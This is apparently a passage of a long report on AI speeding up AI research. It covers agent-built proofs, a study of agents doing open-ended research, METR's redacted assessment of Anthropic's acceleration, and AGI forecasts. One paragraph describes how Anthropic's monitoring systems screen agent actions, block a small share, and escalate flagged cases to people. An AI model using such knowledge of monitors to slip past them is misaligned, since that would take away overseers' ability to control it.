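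The successes were very unevenly spread. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the five problems it solved, including all six at one of them, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the others. This resembles the earlier case in which copies have some chance of solving half of the problems and no chance of solving the rest. The model solved two of the five problems in only one of three attempts each, so more attempts might solve some of the unsolved problems, but most of those probably need a better model.

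What came next may be a better model. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from some source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of these came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The compute used for each solution matters as much as the number solved, but a month before the release, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) criticized AI companies for disclosing little about how they obtained such results.

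Requiring a formal proof probably makes these scores too low. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the written proof was 18 pages long, but a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

### Research without a score

In the study that Salvaggio cites, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. One question was how far developers can control a language model's personality. The other was how to detect that a model for tables of data has been given data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for tokens, additional money for chips, and permission to start as many helpers as it liked. The researchers who wrote those two papers judged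 the results by the standards of a leading conference.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the data and experiments poorly chosen, and one author called the main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

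More time or more tokens would probably not have helped. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Either agent could have given the question to a new helper that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

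An owner could force that step by starting 100 agents separately, if someone could recognise the best paper. The agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft. Both papers deserved rejection, so this doesn't show that the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The team discloses that some of its leading members, including Kapoor, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

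### What made the work divisible

| Project | Agents | Time | Cost | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 64 at peak | 11 days | $165,000 | Existing tests |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | millions of dollars | Lean |
| Erdős problems, each attempt | 1, with optional helpers | up to 72 hours | up to $300 | Lean |
| Unpublished AI papers, each | 1, with optional helpers | 6 days | up to $3,000, plus chips | The original authors |

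A test suite or a formal proof makes it possible to check each part of a project as well as the finished work. An agent that repairs one of Bun's functions can find out within minutes whether it succeeded, and other agents can build on the result without knowing how it was produced. Mathematicians can split a proof into smaller claims and check each one with Lean. The agents in Kirgis's study had no similar way to check whether they had chosen a revealing experiment. The experts could tell only after reading the whole paper, and they drew on months of their own work on the same question.

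The projects also differed in their models and budgets, so the comparison doesn't prove that the checks caused the difference. It does fit Park and colleagues' finding that sharing works best when agents can measure their progress. The effect on the research loop depends on how much of AI research has such a measure. Kirgis and colleagues list several tests in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. They say they don't know how much of the work at the leading companies is of that kind.

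The successful projects are also a selected group. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Anthropic reports that its developers translated ten code packages in a month, but not how many translations they abandoned. OpenAI says it also tried the other Millennium problems, but it took the agents off them partway through, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

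Nor has anyone published a run of the same project with fewer agents. Suppose 64 agents had worked on Bun for the full 11 days. A single agent would have needed 704 days if the work divided perfectly, but only 133 days, about a fifth of the group's total agent time, if λ was 0.6. Sumner's account is consistent with either number. By the same reasoning, at λ = 0.6 a group of 1,000 agents would have taken about two weeks over the Navier–Stokes proof instead of 88 hours. Most mathematicians would have been just as astonished by that, though a group that size might never have found the proof.

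## Records from AI companies and from firms that use AI

AI companies choose which finished projects to announce. Their internal records also cover failed projects and the chips and staff they used, so the records are better evidence than announcements of whether AI speeds up research as a whole. Outsiders rarely see these records, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that tests AI agents, work with its data for eleven weeks.

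### METR's access and main estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews there. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

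Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi reprints long extracts from the assessment, including METR's summary of what it could see. Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, the compute it used for training, its spending on AI agents, the amount of code its staff produced and its internal surveys. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

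METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks". Chan and Huamani describe these in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

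### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence for the doubling is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends a good deal on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure is weaker evidence about Anthropic.

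A single jump can also look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points every year, and then one discovery adds an extra 9. The models gain 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, but the next year they gain 10 again. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace.

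The unreleased models make that harder to believe. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. A document that Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 because it could include newer models. Three models are still a small sample, and another year of scores would be much better evidence that the faster pace will last.

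METR's acceleration figure of 1.9 is the recent rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, so it depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25 per cent higher than the one METR used, the figure would fall to about 1.5.

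### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it thinks other causes played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace, so without AI's contribution Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 times the old pace. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The table repeats the calculation for METR's low and high figures.

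| Today's pace compared with the old one | Pace without AI's contribution | How much AI speeds up today's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

These figures leave out whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, because nobody can observe how Anthropic's research would have gone in the same year without AI. METR is more confident in its finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although Anthropic's training compute has kept growing.

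AI helps mostly by assisting people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration so far has therefore come from AI use that falls well short of the full automation many growth models assume. It fits better with Tadepalli's model, in which progress can accelerate even though people still do some of the tasks.

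METR also looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This somewhat supports premise 4, but METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it learned more and says it is not confident in its present view. The finding also concerns a company that can keep buying chips, not one whose hardware is fixed.

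### The argument about compute

The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes it in a personal capacity, points out that training is only one use of compute. Anthropic's agents use inference compute to write software, design experiments, generate training data and analyse results, and the newsletter says every leading company has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. It also reports the doubts of other sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some complained that METR's public evidence was thin, and others that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

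METR could reply that an agent does research only while it is running on a chip. A company that runs ten times as many agents uses more AI and more compute, so METR can attribute the faster progress to AI and its critics can attribute it to spending without either being wrong.

Future progress depends heavily on how much compute each speedup requires. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress speeds up while compute and other outside inputs stay fixed, and Anthropic's inputs have not stayed fixed. If a company has to give its agents 100 times as much compute to double the pace of its research, the elasticity of its progress with respect to that compute is only about 0.15. Unless the agents improve, the next doubling takes another hundredfold increase.

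OpenAI has already reported one increase of that size in the share of its research compute that goes to coding agents. The share cannot grow that much again unless it is still below 1 per cent, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Further increases would require more chips or better agents. A company could measure the contribution of better agents by giving an old model and a new one the same research tasks and the same compute.

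Hyperdimensional also distinguishes two kinds of recursion. In *weak recursion*, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were for early metalworkers and railways were for building more railways. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. The author thinks METR found good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

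He supports this with his suspicion that human researchers specify METR's "well-specified tasks". But METR's phrase describes the tests on which Anthropic's models improved, not who assigns work inside the company. METR's separate finding that AI mostly assists people supports his conclusion better.

Weak recursion could still produce accelerating growth. In the growth models, acceleration depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, and that effect could be very strong even if people directed every step. The author does want laws that keep people in control of AI development, because he thinks no amount of technological progress is worth giving up that control.

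In his sceptical essay, published in late September before METR's result, Naam argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. METR's figures count against the claim that nothing has sped up at Anthropic. They don't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, since a weaker loop can also raise the pace for a while. If research would have slowed down without AI, a comparison with the old pace understates AI's contribution, but part of that contribution only offsets the slowdown.

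### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the material that METR saw but could not describe included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of obstacles and forecasts.

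Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, and said it is hard to tell exactly how much. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

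METR says that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to put it together. The hidden evidence may therefore be no stronger than the public evidence, though Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it is. It persuaded people who had seen it, but readers cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

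One reason to trust METR's judgement is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not trying to confirm what it already believed. However, one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized a company's redactions.

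A separate arrangement may produce evidence that is easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and much the same access as its own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, but the company can remove some kinds of information, including customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

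### What Anthropic told the public in August

METR's access also made it possible to compare the public and private versions of an Anthropic report, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one early indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

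The public wording was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would have assumed a larger gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Some of Anthropic's rules depend on this number. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for when AI dramatically accelerates progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

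Shortly before METR published, Anthropic warned possible investors more strongly than it had warned the public in August. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, quoted by Hyperdimensional, the company said that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Rapid progress attracts investors but also invites regulation, so an AI company has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate such figures, and the direction of any bias in its reports is hard to guess.

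### Measuring how much of the work AI does

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index sorts the company's AI research into levels from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it.

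In February 2026, less than 1 per cent of the work was at AL4. By August, the figure was 26 per cent, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work. AI had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

These percentages do not measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double the overall pace, the other 74 per cent would also have to go about one and a half times as fast, which is possible because AI helps with most of it.

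The levels also depend on someone's judgement of who led a task. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work, and no standard method lets outsiders compare its 26 per cent with another company's figure.

As of August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is roughly ten for each of the 3,000 or so employees the company had in late 2025, though the staff has probably grown since. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent AI progress. Anthropic alone now runs that many agents, yet its progress has only about doubled in pace. Each agent evidently adds much less than a good researcher, as one would expect if most agents are carrying out pieces of a person's project.

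The same data partly show how a company supervises so many copies. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions. Software checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people. This keeps the human effort small, but the checks look for dangerous or unauthorized behaviour, so somebody still has to find out whether an experiment was worth running.

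Some of Anthropic's other figures lack outside confirmation. The company says that about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research went to safety in one week of July. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

### What employees can and cannot report

The largest figures for AI's contribution come from its users' own estimates. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that figure.

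METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the company. Suppose a researcher used to write one analysis a day and now gets twelve from an agent. She can truthfully say that she produces twelve times as many, but without the agent she would have written only the most useful one. If the other eleven together are only as useful as that one, her useful output has doubled.

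Even a real twelvefold gain could be consistent with research going only twice as fast. Forethought's example of the research loop sets λ, the parallelization penalty, at 0.6 and attributes half of progress to labour. Twelve times as much labour then makes research 12^0.3, or about 2.1 times, as fast, and six times as much makes it 1.7 times as fast. The agreement with METR's estimate is partly luck, because the result for twelvefold labour varies from about 1.5 to 3 as λ goes from 0.3 to 0.9. But the calculation does show that huge gains for individuals can produce much smaller gains for the company.

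*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports on a more careful study that Anthropic made of its staff in August 2025. The company surveyed 132 engineers, interviewed 53 people at length and examined records of how staff used its coding tool. The engineers said they could hand over at most a fifth of their tasks completely, mostly tedious ones. They also said AI let them take on work outside their usual expertise. An hourly comparison misses that benefit, because an engineer who could not have done the work without AI has no earlier speed to compare with.

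A survey can also understate AI's role. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its questions were badly framed and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

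Comparing successive surveys helps only if respondents judge AI against the same standard each time. An engineer who has used agents for a year may no longer remember how long a task took by hand, and may have stopped doing the kinds of task that agents handle badly. A company could avoid both problems by randomly assigning similar tasks to be done with or without AI, and timing each one until the work is accepted.

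### From activity to profit

Company records mix together four things that can change at very different rates. *Activity* is the work people and agents do, such as writing code or using tokens. *Output* is finished work that others can use. *Capability* is what an AI model can do when tested. *Profit* is what a firm has left after paying its costs.

Even in software, where AI has advanced furthest, activity has grown much more than output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang find that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Amdahl's law may explain the difference. If writing code makes up 36 per cent of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while testing, review and design take as long as before, releases rise by 30 per cent. Developers may also have used some of the new code to make each release larger or better,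 which a count of releases would not measure.

Output and profit can move in opposite directions. A hypothetical software firm has revenue of $10 million a year and costs of $8 million. It spends another $500,000 on AI tools and releases 30 per cent more software. If customers pay 10 per cent more in total, its profit rises from $2 million to $2.5 million. If all its rivals buy the same tools and competition keeps its revenue at $10 million, its profit falls to $1.5 million and its customers get more software for the same money.

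Weak profits among AI's customers are therefore poor evidence that AI is useless to them. Their spending on AI is a more direct measure for the economic loop than their profits, because the AI developer in the example receives $500,000 in both cases and can spend it on chips.

### Revenue and the money for compute

The revenue of the leading AI companies has been growing faster each year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. His figures leave out Google's Gemini. He thinks AI is probably worth more to customers than they pay for it, because competition from open models keeps prices down.

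Todd shows that much of this acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies, though it looks like the economic loop speeding up. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate approaches Anthropic's. The table illustrates this with two invented companies, one growing 3.5-fold every year and the other 10-fold.

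| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2-fold |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1-fold |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6-fold |

Neither company's growth rate ever rises, although the growth rate of the total does. The test for the economic loop is whether Anthropic can keep growing 10-fold a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue and can no longer grow by taking customers from others.

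These companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, faster than the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI estimates has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The companies must have used a larger share of that capacity or earned more from each unit of it. Their share can't grow forever, so in the long run their revenue can outgrow the supply of chips only if customers pay more for each hour of a chip's time. That could happen if better models make each hour more valuable, and the higher prices would give chip makers a strong reason to build more factories.

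A company also has to decide how much of its compute to use for making money. According to a post in the introduction to Naam's essay, Noam Brown says that OpenAI's top priority is using AI to do AI research, ahead of making models that sell. Such a company gives up some income now in the hope of a better model later. It can do this for longer if investors, as well as customers, pay for its chips.

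Outside investment makes the strength of the economic loop harder to measure. Anthropic's planned listing could be the largest sale of new shares ever, according to Chan and Huamani. The money could pay for compute long before customers bring in enough income to cover it. Spending on chips would then rise because investors expect AI to earn a great deal, whether or not it has yet. If the income did not follow, investors would eventually stop investing, and the company could expand only as fast as its sales allowed.

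## Forecasts and expert surveys

Investors who pay for an AI company's chips before its customers do are relying on a forecast, and the forecasts differ widely. In 2026, serious forecasters gave dates from 2027 to about 2050 for AI that could do most mental work. Some of the difference comes from what they were dating. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses three milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.
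- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can do every part of AI research.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

The second milestone is enough for the research loop, but the economic loop needs something closer to the third. Forecasters who expect the third milestone within months of the second assume premise 5, that skill at AI research carries over to other work.

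### AI 2027 and its revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded the AI Futures Project and published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the plot. AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they start to speed up AI research substantially. They pass human level in the middle of that year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agrees that the authors thought the dates and the shape of the acceleration were reasonable but did not think every concrete event was likely.

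The group has since moved its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before that point. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for an Automated Coder was earlier, at late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028.

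Then METR reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecasting group's response in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All its forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Lifland's median date for the researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group says METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so the new dates depend heavily on a document whose best evidence Anthropic removed. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worries that some people are overreacting.

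Small changes in the inputs can move these dates by a year or more. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at the leading companies twice as productive, a gain of 100%. He guessed that this gain doubled every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20 times the productivity, a gain of 1,900%. Growing from 100% to 1,900% takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If AI made engineers only 1.2 times as productive, a starting gain of 20%, it would take 33 months. If the starting gain were 100% but doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction for one unusually strong model, it would take 15 months.

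### From a doubling to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work far more. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, their rate of improvement has to rise by more than a factor of two. She uses a range of two to three.
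2. Finding better algorithms takes experimental compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute hasn't changed, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or roughly four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. After several months of this, she guesses that the gain needs to be about tenfold.

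Cotra's tenfold acceleration means that each researcher gets through ten days' work in a day, which is worth much more than having ten times the staff. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The table applies her first two steps to METR's low, central and high estimates. It assumes that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally, that compute's contribution hasn't changed, and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR guessed.

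| Anthropic's pace compared with before | How much AI speeds up algorithmic progress | Gain in labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| 3 times | 2.8 times | 7.7 times |

METR's evidence is therefore compatible with a gain of between twofold and nearly eightfold, before the third step. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain reported by Anthropic's staff, but METR considers those reports very weak evidence.

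A large gain in labour also doesn't show that the next gain will be easy. The squaring in the second step is correct only if ρ, which measures how well labour can replace experimental compute, is zero. If ρ were −0.4, as estimated for manufacturing, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take 22 times the labour instead of nine times, and no amount of labour could make progress more than about six times as fast. A company close to that limit would report very large productivity gains just before its progress stopped accelerating.

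Benjamin Todd reaches a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's index of how much research AI leads. According to thezvi, he projects that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His method assumes that the remaining tasks will be no harder to hand over to AI than earlier ones.

### What the surveys asked

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked directly about acceleration. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records in general forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a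 year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two.

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

Most of the disagreement about research disappeared when respondents imagined AI that could do month-long projects. Nearly all of the change in forecasts came from the superforecasters, who had mainly doubted that such AI would arrive in time. Imagining AI that beat people at day-long research tasks changed the forecasts very little, partly because many respondents already expected it by 2027.

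Even when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, the superforecasters still gave far lower chances than the experts to extreme events in society. These events included world energy use doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts mostly took the acceleration to mean that AI could do everything people can, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects. These are largely disagreements about premises 4 and 5. There were so few respondents that one or two different people could have changed the medians, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

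The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of AI experts, which it surveyed in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree that it exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, and a group of superforecasters gave 2047.

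In most respects, that definition is no stricter than the AI Futures Project's third milestone, which requires AI to match the very best experts. Definitions therefore can't explain most of a gap of more than 20 years. Some of the gap may exist because the panel answered six months before METR's report and because the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows development down. The rest comes from different beliefs about how quickly AI will master the occupations it is worst at. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

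In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, took a position closer to the AI Futures Project's. Their paper reports that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In METR's pilot, the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate when they assumed AI could do projects only a month long.

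Garicano and Imas, the economists who found that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, give more weight to spending. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI. If spending is the main cause, forecasters have to explain who will keep paying, whereas Cotra's extrapolation doesn't depend on new investors.

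Better records from inside the companies could settle some disagreements. In a debate with Cotra, Arvind Narayanan said he would change his mind about much if those records showed AI systems quickly gaining authority over broad areas, including purchasing and large sums of money. Cotra agrees with him about what such a change would mean, but not about whether it will happen.

### Guesses inside the models

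The growth models also use forecasts as inputs. Forethought's simulation of a software explosion requires values for the initial speed-up, the parallelization penalty and the distance to the limits of software, and nobody has measured any of these for fully automated research.

An online critic objected that about half the inputs to the first speed-up came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and that the paper didn't justify its parallelization penalty. The critic also asked why the brain's way of learning should leave room for a 3- to 30-fold improvement rather than a 300-fold or 3-million-fold one. The critic argued that a 40-page paper with simulations and equations would lead readers to greatly overestimate the evidence behind the forecast.

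A co-author replied that the model is only four lines of code, and the paper is long because it estimates each input from several angles. He agreed that the figure for the brain was especially ungrounded and that the range should probably be much wider. But he pointed out that a wider range would raise the chance of a very large explosion as well as the uncertainty. He argued that writing the guesses down as a model lets other people replace them and see what changes. He also removed the word "exactly" from a description that said the paper showed how big the explosion would be.

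The author is right that the model makes the guesses easier to examine. In Forethought's example, the copies make research about 15 times faster if λ is 0.6, 9 times if it is 0.3 and 25 times if it is 0.9. The critic complains that the choice of λ isn't justified. That choice changes the size of the first jump, but all three values give a large one. The distance to the limits matters more because it determines how long the acceleration can last. Expert interviews are a very weak way to estimate that distance.

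### How earlier forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that predicted the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten judges it remarkably accurate, with a few exceptions. The post predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would limit chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda it predicted did not appear.

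Events have moved somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* projected. In an early review, the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and by mid-2026 it had raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. The group also conceded that China had not merged its companies' AI projects as the scenario described. After METR's report, it calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

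Other forecasts have been too cautious. Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, known as *Biological Anchors*, put human-level AI at about 2050, and she later moved the date to about 2040, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* recounts. She has done well on shorter-term forecasts, coming third out of more than 400 entrants in a 2025 forecasting survey, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, thezvi reports. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says two successive generations of models exceeded his expectations. Anthropic has made a bolder forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this is unlikely.

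Most of these forecasts are judged by benchmarks, which Naam thinks make the bold ones look more accurate than they are. Using records that the companies published, he estimates that in real work, models complete 80 per cent of tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long, and those in *AI 2027*'s fast scenario are more than 100 times as long. The gap grew between June and October.

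Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist at an AI company might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Employees also choose which tasks to give the models and may try harder ones as the models improve, while a benchmark's tasks stay the same. These points don't explain the whole gap, and it is hard to see how models that often fail at 20-minute tasks could soon run a laboratory alone.

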